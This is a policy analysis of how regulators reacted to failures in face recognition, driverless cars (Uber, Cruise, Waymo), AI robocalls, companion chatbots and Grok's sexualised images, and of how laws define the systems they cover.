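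The ACLU of Florida counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States and says that more than half involved such a line-up. That is a small number compared with the more than 8,000 searches a month that FACES alone handles, but nobody keeps an official count, and cases can take years to emerge. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, and the public did not learn of it until April 2026.

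Other officers made arrests without even a line-up. In Reno, Nevada, an arresting officer testified in January 2026 that a match required corroboration and that he had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud, although he was not at the bank at the time. He says a detective relied only on a match, against department policy.

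In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead and ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. If other courts agree, officers who break the sole-basis rule could have to pay damages, whatever their department's policy says. But the ruling would not obviously help Dillon or Richardson, because a line-up looks like corroboration. Their cases depend more on another of the judge's points, that a warrant application should fully describe how police identified the suspect.

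Detroit bars arrests based only on a face recognition match followed by a line-up, and the ACLU of Florida says Indiana does too. The ACLU of Florida's complaint includes no wrongful arrests in Detroit from after the police department changed its procedures in 2023. That is encouraging, but such cases emerge slowly, so it is too early to say that the rule works.

### Clearview: a ban that does not depend on errors

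The same month Detroit police arrested Williams, *The New York Times* revealed that a little-known company, Clearview AI, had copied more than three billion pictures from websites and social networks and was letting police search them by face. People objected to being put in a police search tool without being asked, rather than to a mistaken match.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, which the European Parliament added during the negotiations. The Act does not name Clearview, but no other company was as closely associated with the practice, so the company's exposure very likely contributed to the ban. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France had already used the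 GDPR against the practice, each fining Clearview €20 million in 2022.

The scraping ban has no exceptions, but the Act's ban on live face recognition by police has exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. One reason may be that better software does not address the objection to scraping. It does make a ban based on false matches harder to defend. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, avoids this weakness by arguing that police face recognition is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not".

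Another, less principled explanation is that European police had not come to depend on Clearview, so banning its method disrupted their work little. In the United States, where many forces use it, the company is still in business. A judge in Cleveland threw out evidence in a murder case because police had obtained a search warrant with a Clearview match, which he compared to an anonymous tip, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Like Detroit's chief in Williams's case, he objected to how police had used the match.

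### When a tool disappears for good

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, from chatbots to welfare systems, and found that 24 ended with an organisation abandoning the tool. They divide the process into discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death", though campaigns often skip or repeat steps. In most successful cases, the owner gave up the tool voluntarily. Court cases took much longer, often years.

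Consumer products were dropped faster than tools that organisations use on people who may not know about them. Twitter's users could see how its algorithm cropped pictures, but a suspect may never learn that software suggested their name. Stand-alone products were also easier to drop than tools that other work depends on. Police face recognition is harder to drop for both reasons, since suspects rarely see it and detectives build investigations around it.

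The figure of 24 overstates how many tools disappeared, because the study counts a product as abandoned if at least one customer drops it. PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, counts as abandoned because some cities cancelled their contracts. The company kept dozens of others and changed its name to Geolitica, and another police technology firm later bought some of its intellectual property. The researchers also chose well-documented campaigns, so 24 out of 40 is not a general success rate.

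All the relevant laws they found banned the use of a technology but not its development. A company that loses one city as a customer can therefore keep improving its product and sell it to another, or wait for the first city to relax its ban. Police can also get around a ban while it is in force. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

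## Driverless cars: how crashes change permits and reporting duties

American regulators have a fairly good count of how far driverless cars travel and how often they crash, whereas nobody knows how many face recognition searches end in a wrongful arrest. Regulators can also restrict a company's permit within days, without waiting for a legislature. Failures by Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026 each led to the company losing permission to drive in some places. The general rules changed much more slowly, and often for other reasons.

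States decide which driverless cars may use their roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets vehicle safety standards and deals with defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot require them.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

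| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around it |
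| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; system holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and starts to slow down gently |

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, and the car could have stopped in less than half that distance within its own braking limits. But the software failed to predict her path. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross.

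Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, it would have been traveling at under 20 mph if the maximum braking Uber allowed had taken full effect 1.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the test system was driving.

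That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had made inattention more likely. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

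The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Uber itself made the most specific changes. It removed the one-second delay, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

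### What Arizona and Congress did

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test a week later, which mainly prevented the company from restarting tests there. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. In December it resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

Road death rates make the suspension easy to defend. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, or about 1.1 for every 100 million miles driven. Uber had driven a few million test miles. At the national rate, three million miles would produce about 0.03 deaths, and Uber had already had one. A single death cannot establish Uber's true rate, but it was a good reason to stop and investigate.

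Arizona, however, did not change its general rules. An order the governor had issued 17 days before the crash required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars met certain conditions. Uber did not have to submit anything because it had an operator in the car, but the crash happened because that operator was not watching the road. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every company to explain how it would deal with inattentive operators, and that experts review the plans before the state issued a permit. By November 2019 the state had set up a research institute but no such process, and the NTSB criticised its "inaction".

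The crash probably helped stop federal legislation on driverless cars. The House had passed a bill in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved a similar one the following month. The bills would have let each manufacturer sell tens of thousands of cars a year that did not meet standards written for human drivers, and barred states from setting their own performance standards. Several Democratic senators were already blocking the Senate bill over safety when Herzberg died. Her death strengthened their case, and the bill expired at the end of 2018.

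It is hard to say whether this made the roads safer. The bills would have removed some protections but also required companies to submit safety reports to the federal government. A year later the NTSB asked NHTSA to require and evaluate such reports. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March, but the reports remained voluntary.

### The federal crash reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021) explains that this Standing General Order covers both automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. An automated driving system does all the driving under at least some conditions, whereas advanced driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human supervises. NHTSA already had the authority to collect this information, so it did not need Congress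 to act.

The Tempe crash was at most a distant cause of NHTSA's order, which came more than three years later, under a new administration. By then, several crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance had attracted attention. They better explain why the order covered driver assistance, which Uber was not testing.

A company must report a crash if the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it and the crash had one of the listed outcomes. According to NHTSA, these include a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, and certain property damage. The 30-second window prevents companies from avoiding the duty by having the system switch off just before a crash. In Tempe, Uber's operator grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the automated system off. If the duty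 had depended on who was driving at impact, the crash would have counted as an ordinary one by a human driver.

NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The last amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, made it considerably lighter.

| | Original approach | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe crashes | Report within one day, update after ten | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly report, however small the damage | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000 and other conditions apply |
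| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports it | One report is enough, unless another company has different information |
| Month without crashes | Report anyway | No report |

Companies can have more than a month to report a minor crash. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a company that hears of a crash on 12 November and has until 15 December to report it.

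The 2025 changes were part of a policy to help the industry grow, not a response to an accident. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes an official calling them first steps towards making America more welcoming to new vehicle technology. ASA's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025) reports that the same policy opened an exemption programme to American-made cars. Until then, only foreign-made driverless cars could use it to avoid requirements for parts such as windscreen wipers, which a car without a human driver may not need.

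Some of the narrowing was sensible, since fewer duplicate reports should make the data better. NHTSA warns that several companies may have reported the same crash with different details, so the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes. But the $1,000 threshold makes trends harder to follow. If a company has 100 minor crashes a year and 20 of them cause less than $1,000 in damage, its reported count can fall to 80 even if its driving hasn't improved.

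The data have other weaknesses. Companies do not report their mileage under the order, so the company with the most crashes may simply drive the most. Companies also have better information about some crashes than others, because a car full of sensors records bumps that a human driver might never mention. Even so, NHTSA has used the reports to encourage several voluntary recalls, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

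### Cruise: a crash and an incomplete account

The order also gave the federal government a way to punish Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a woman crossing a street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and then stopped.

Up to this point, a human driver might have done no better. But the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its standard response was to pull over. The car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. An attentive human would have known that the car had hit someone and would have checked before driving on.

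Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had planned to show a video of the crash without explaining it. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its initial report to NHTSA.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it first learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

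| Part of the event | What happened | Official consequences for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| First impact | A human driver hit the woman and fled | None |
| Second impact | Cruise's car braked but hit her | No separate penalty |
| Dragging | Cruise's car pulled over with her underneath | Permits suspended; recall of 950 cars to change the software |
| Disclosure | Cruise did not tell regulators about the dragging | Permits suspended; about $2.1 million in penalties |

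All the financial penalties were for failures in disclosure. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which also regulates taxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The omission was much easier to punish than the driving because the authorities had clear rules about truthful reporting, but no federal standard set out what a driverless car should do after hitting a pedestrian.

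It is harder to tell which of the two problems led Cruise to lose its permits, because the DMV knew about both before it acted. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. An analysis from the California Assembly's transportation committee still describes Cruise as having lost both permits.

### California's later rules

On 28 April 2026 the DMV approved a broad revision of its rules. Under the new rules, as Fredly (2026) describes them in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service to the public. Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, and heavy vehicles must complete 500,000.

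The rules include wider data reporting, new standards for the staff who assist cars remotely and more ways to enforce permits, according to Sierra Daily News. These address some of what went wrong with Cruise, since a regulator with more data depends less on a company's own account of a crash. But requiring companies to report more does not guarantee that they will report honestly, as Cruise already had to report the crash and still left out the most important part.

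Several other changes had little to do with the dragging. Emergency officials can now tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* says the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes. San Francisco's firefighters had complained about driverless cars getting in their way well before October 2023. Police can also cite driverless cars, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports. This closes a gap in traffic law, which was written as if every car had a driver to ticket.

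The revision also lifted California's ban on testing driverless heavy trucks, a change the industry had long wanted. The DMV published its first formal draft in April 2025 and took comments on a revised version until 18 December, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. The final rules therefore added duties and removed a restriction, much as the EU's 2026 amendments banned fake nude images and delayed other obligations. Cruise's crash probably made the reporting and enforcement provisions easier to justify, but it does not explain the whole package.

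### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and by late 2026 was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), incidents in construction zones led to a first restriction in May 2026. Waymo paused freeway rides across the country, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

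The corrections did not work well enough. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a motorist's video of it spread widely on social media (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

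On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, where the order did not apply. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and similar hazards.

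The DMV's stated reason was that cars kept entering construction zones, although the video got much of the attention. The recall documents support that reason. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, so the federal crash reporting order did not cover them. These near misses revealed a repeated fault. The May restriction makes it unlikely that the DMV was reacting only to the video.

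Waymo issued two recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police gave hand signals. A company can change the software remotely, so recalled cars do not necessarily have to go to a garage. On 30 November one of the recalls still had no permanent fix.

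At the start of December, Waymo could still drive on California's city streets, but it needed a human driver on the state's freeways. Companies had to report crashes to the federal government under the lighter 2025 order, and NHTSA could still act on defects.

### Comparing the reaction with the risk

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. In September 2026 it published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. The analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than comparable human drivers would have had.

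Waymo's researchers calculate its crash rate by dividing the number of crashes it reports to the federal government by its driverless miles. To estimate the rate for human drivers, they use police crash records and mileage data from the areas where Waymo operates. They give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most and add an estimate of the injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This last adjustment is reasonable, but it raises the human rate and so makes Waymo look better.

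Waymo announced that it had been involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had expressed its record in this way. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo had about 185. If the human estimate were 30% too high, the right number would be 789, and Waymo's reduction would still be 77%. The error in the human estimate would therefore have to be very large to reverse the result.

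An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million Waymo miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This reduction is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82%, because the two studies cover different distances and kinds of crash.

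The advantage also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

Critics question both the crash data and the standard of safety. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so past miles may be a poor guide to the cars now on the road. He also thinks matching or moderately beating human drivers is not enough, and that a company should be "magnitudes safer" if it wants to expand. Crash data cannot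 settle this last point, because it is a judgement about what the public should accept.

Even 270 million miles are too few to measure a death rate reliably. At the 2018 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so a difference of one or two deaths would greatly change the comparison.

Averages can also hide a particular fault. Waymo's analysis implies that its cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. The eleven closed-lane incidents injured nobody, so they do not add to the 18. Waymo gave roughly three million rides in the same 40 days, but most of them probably never came near a closed freeway lane, so they are not evidence that the cars can handle one. The failure rate depends on how often Waymo's cars met such a closure, which Waymo has not published. If they met 1,100, they failed in 1% of cases, and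 if they met 110, they failed in 10%.

A rare fault can still be dangerous if the possible harm is severe. If, for example, a car had a 1 in 200 chance of killing a worker each time it entered a freeway work zone, eleven entries would carry about a 5% chance of at least one death, and the risk would grow with the fleet. One film can show engineers and regulators a situation that the software handles badly and that they should look for elsewhere, though it cannot show how common the fault is.

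The DMV's response fits the evidence fairly well. It barred Waymo's cars from freeways, where the fault occurred, and left them on city streets, where most of their good record comes from. Cruise, by contrast, lost all its driverless operations in the state. The freeway ban may still lead to some injuries, because some passengers will now travel with human drivers, who crash more often on average. Nobody can yet calculate whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes, since that would require a separate comparison of Waymo and human drivers on freeways.

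## Chatbots and fake images: how lawmakers write a definition around one case

A regulator that suspends a permit can name the company whose cars failed, but lawmakers who respond to a harmful chatbot or a fake image have to describe a kind of software in general words. Those words decide which similar harms the rule covers. Lawmakers can define the software by what it produces, what kind of product it is, what someone intends to do with it, or what it can do. Three failures between 2024 and 2026 led to different choices: a phone call imitating President Joe Biden's voice, the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and the sexualised images people made with Grok.

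### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a faked version of Joe Biden's voice told them to stay at home. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the fake. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991.

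The FCC could act this fast because Congress had already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Goodwin's *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024) points out that the Act defines neither term. The FCC therefore needed only a declaratory ruling, which explains what an existing law means.

The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls on 15 November 2023, according to Akin's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Goodwin says the FCC already held that its rules covered AI-generated voices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) describes the proposed ruling as "seemingly in response" to both the New Hampshire call and comments from 26 state attorneys general. The call probably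 explains why the ruling came in February, but the FCC had settled on its interpretation beforehand.

Small changes to the facts show how much depends on the word "voice" and on the telephone.

| Altered facts | Does the rule on artificial and prerecorded voices apply? |
|---|---|
| An AI voice answers voters' questions live | Yes |
| A person on the line plays AI-made clips that sound like live speech | Yes |
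| A human impressionist records the message | Yes, because the voice is prerecorded |
| A human impressionist rings each voter in person | No |
| Someone posts the fake clip online or plays it on the radio | No |
| Someone sends the same lie as a text message | No |

The second row comes from the ruling itself. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that the restrictions apply even if a live agent controls the voice. The third row suggests that the ruling was hardly necessary for the case that prompted it, because the fake Biden message was a recording and the word "prerecorded" arguably covered it already. The ruling matters more for software that generates its replies during the call.

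The last three rows could mislead a voter just as badly. The *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2024) on the ruling gave the examples of a fake Tom Hanks selling dental plans online and "a vile video featuring Taylor Swift". Neither was a phone call, so the ruling did not cover them.

Phone calls that use AI voices are "legal but subject to a range of restrictions", according to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although many headlines said the FCC had banned them. The restrictions mostly concern consent rather than deception. The law can prohibit an honest AI-voiced reminder to vote if it goes to a mobile phone without consent, but it does not prohibit a human caller from lying.

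The FCC did punish Kramer, but under a different law, fining him $6 million in September 2024 for faking the number the calls appeared to come from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. The same month, the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act, so a judge may now reject the reading that the FCC adopted so quickly. A formal rule would be a firmer basis. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, a 2024 proposal, would define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them.

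### Teenagers who confided in chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later campaigned for SB 243, a California bill on "companion chatbots" that state senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit, he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it.

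The bill was already before the Senate when Raine died, so his death cannot have prompted it. But his parents sued OpenAI in late August, about two weeks before the final votes, and the publicity must have made the bill harder to oppose. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records majorities of 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

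Before their deaths, Setzer had used Character.AI, which offered characters to befriend, and Raine had used ChatGPT, which OpenAI sold as a general assistant. A definition written closely around Setzer's case would not have covered Raine's.

SB 243 probably covers both. It applies to a system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", as quoted by the law firm ZwillGen. The system must also be able to keep up a relationship over several interactions. The definition of "companion chatbot" therefore mostly describes a capability rather than a product. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* concludes that, unless an exemption applies, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it.

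An earlier version of California's chatbot law exempted only bots "used solely for customer service", according to the Legislature's analysis. The final law also exempts bots used only for purposes such as technical assistance, business operations or productivity, as well as some voice-controlled speakers. If a teenager asks an assistant for help with an essay and later talks to it about loneliness, the assistant is no longer used only for productivity. OpenAI would struggle to claim the exemption for ChatGPT as a whole, but a company selling a narrower study tool might argue that "used" refers to the use it designed the tool for.

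The definition can also be too broad. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. A hotel's booking assistant that remembers guests and chats pleasantly about their families could, on a literal reading, meet some social needs. But a chatbot that forgets everything after each conversation may fall outside the law because it cannot sustain a relationship, even though it could give a suicidal teenager the same dangerous reply in a single evening.

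New York had passed its own law earlier in 2025. Its definition refers to a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history and raise subjects unprompted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California's definition does not, which makes it slightly broader. A company whose chatbot only responds to what the user brings up therefore has a better argument that the chatbot falls outside New York's law than California's, even if the conversations are otherwise identical.

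A company can fall under the definition and still not have to do much. SB 243 requires companies to have a published protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and the protocol must at least refer those users to a crisis service. OpenAI told the court in Raine's case that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, requiring a referral would have added nothing. His parents' complaint was mainly about the other things ChatGPT told him.

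On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this could amount to a complete ban on minors using companion chatbots. He had a point about the wording, since a company can make a general chatbot less likely to say something harmful but can hardly show that it is incapable of doing so.

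SB 243's extra protections for minors apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 may not receive them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a follow-up bill would require operators to prevent sexually explicit exchanges once they have "actual knowledge that a user is a minor". This would add a duty but still leave out teenagers who lie about their age.

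The best-known lawsuits do not depend on any of these definitions, because the deaths happened before the law took effect. The families relied instead on older rules about negligence and defective products. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month under the state's consumer protection law. General laws like these do not require a court to decide whether something is a "companion", but they are usually invoked only after somebody has been harmed. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* adds its own right to sue for people injured by a violation.

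### Grok in Britain and the United States

British and American authorities responded to Grok's images mostly with laws they already had. In June 2025 the British Parliament passed a law making it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the scandal. Its plan to ban nudification tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, dates from mid-December 2025, shortly before the scandal over Grok's picture editor. This is some evidence that the EU, too, might eventually have adopted such a ban without Grok.

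The scandal exposed a gap in Britain's Online Safety Act, which Parliament had written for search engines and for services on which users share content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could investigate the images people posted on X, and it opened a case on 12 January. It said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created them. The app could produce the same picture of the same victim, but unlike X, it did not let users share images with each other. Ministers then promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

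The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, predates the controversy over xAI's chatbot, Grok. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, including AI fakes, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the offence depends on publication, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone does not commit it, and neither does a company merely by supplying the tool. In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a further bill to let victims sue, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images.

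### How the EU worded its ban

The EU went further by adding a prohibited practice to the AI Act. Spain proposed the ban in early 2026 with French support. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records other governments' comments. Ireland supported the ban but wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Finland opposed adding prohibitions that could delay the rest of the package, which had to pass before August.

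For a while, Finland's position seemed to prevail. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026), dated 6 March, lists no change to the Act's prohibitions. A week later, the governments' negotiating position included the ban. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reported that France and Spain had "won their case" with support from Germany and Slovakia.

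Parliament wrote its own version later that month. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) prints the two drafts side by side, so readers can see what changed before the final law.

| | Council draft, 13 March | Parliament draft, 26 March | Final law, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | "Capable of generating" the material | "Alters, manipulates or artificially generates" it | "Generates or manipulates" it |
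| Material | Intimate images, video and audio; child sexual abuse material | Intimate images and video | Same as Council draft |
| Safeguards that protect a provider not aiming to make the material | Effective | Effective | "Reasonable and adequate" |
| Banned use | Any use of a system the ban covers | Use of such a system, with an exemption for those who put effective safeguards in place | Use for the purpose of making the material |

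Read literally, the Council's draft would have forbidden an advertising agency to draw a mountain with an image generator that lacked safeguards against fake nudes. Under the final law, the provider of such a generator breaks the law, but the agency may still use it to draw the mountain. If an employee bypasses a well-protected generator's safeguards to make a fake nude of a colleague, the agency may be liable instead of the provider. The European Union's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also exclude images that a user makes by accident.

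Spain's government was still using the broader language in May. La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) described the ban as covering systems "capable of generating" the material and did not mention safeguards.

The standard for safeguards matters most to companies like xAI. Suppose an image-editing tool blocks 999 of every 1,000 attempts to undress someone. A million attempts would still produce 1,000 images. Under either draft, a regulator could have argued that these safeguards were not effective. Under the final law, the provider can reply that its measures match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images, which the recitals accept as adequate. That seems fair to a provider that has tried hard, but it does little for the people in those 1,000 images.

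More surprisingly, an unknown but probably large share of the images behind the scandal would fall outside the ban it led to. The ban covers realistic depictions of sexual activity or of "intimate parts", which the recitals list as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It does not cover partly nude pictures that hide these parts. Many Grok users had asked for women in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, but its definition included people in swimwear and underwear. Data protection law may still apply to images outside the ban.

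Other exclusions are easier to defend. Cartoons and pictures of invented adults do not expose a real person's body. The law also permits changes to an existing intimate picture, such as a new background or better contrast, if they do not make it more revealing. An abuser could use an editing tool to improve a stolen photograph in these ways, but people could also use it on pictures of themselves, and sharing the stolen photograph may already be a crime.

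EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators used "the wrong process", because the Act already provided for a review of its prohibitions. A review would have been slower but would have allowed more time to consider cases like the bikini pictures.

### Output, product, purpose or capability

Each way of defining a system tends to make its own mistakes.

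| Definition by | Example | Similar harm it can miss | What it can wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | An artificial voice on a call | The same voice in an online video | An honest reminder to vote |
| Product | A ban on "nudifier" apps alone | A general chatbot with a picture editor | An app that checks for consent |
| Purpose | The EU's rule on use | Harm that nobody intended | Little, if the purpose is clear |
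| Capability | The Council's March draft; SB 243 | A chatbot without a memory | General tools in harmless use |

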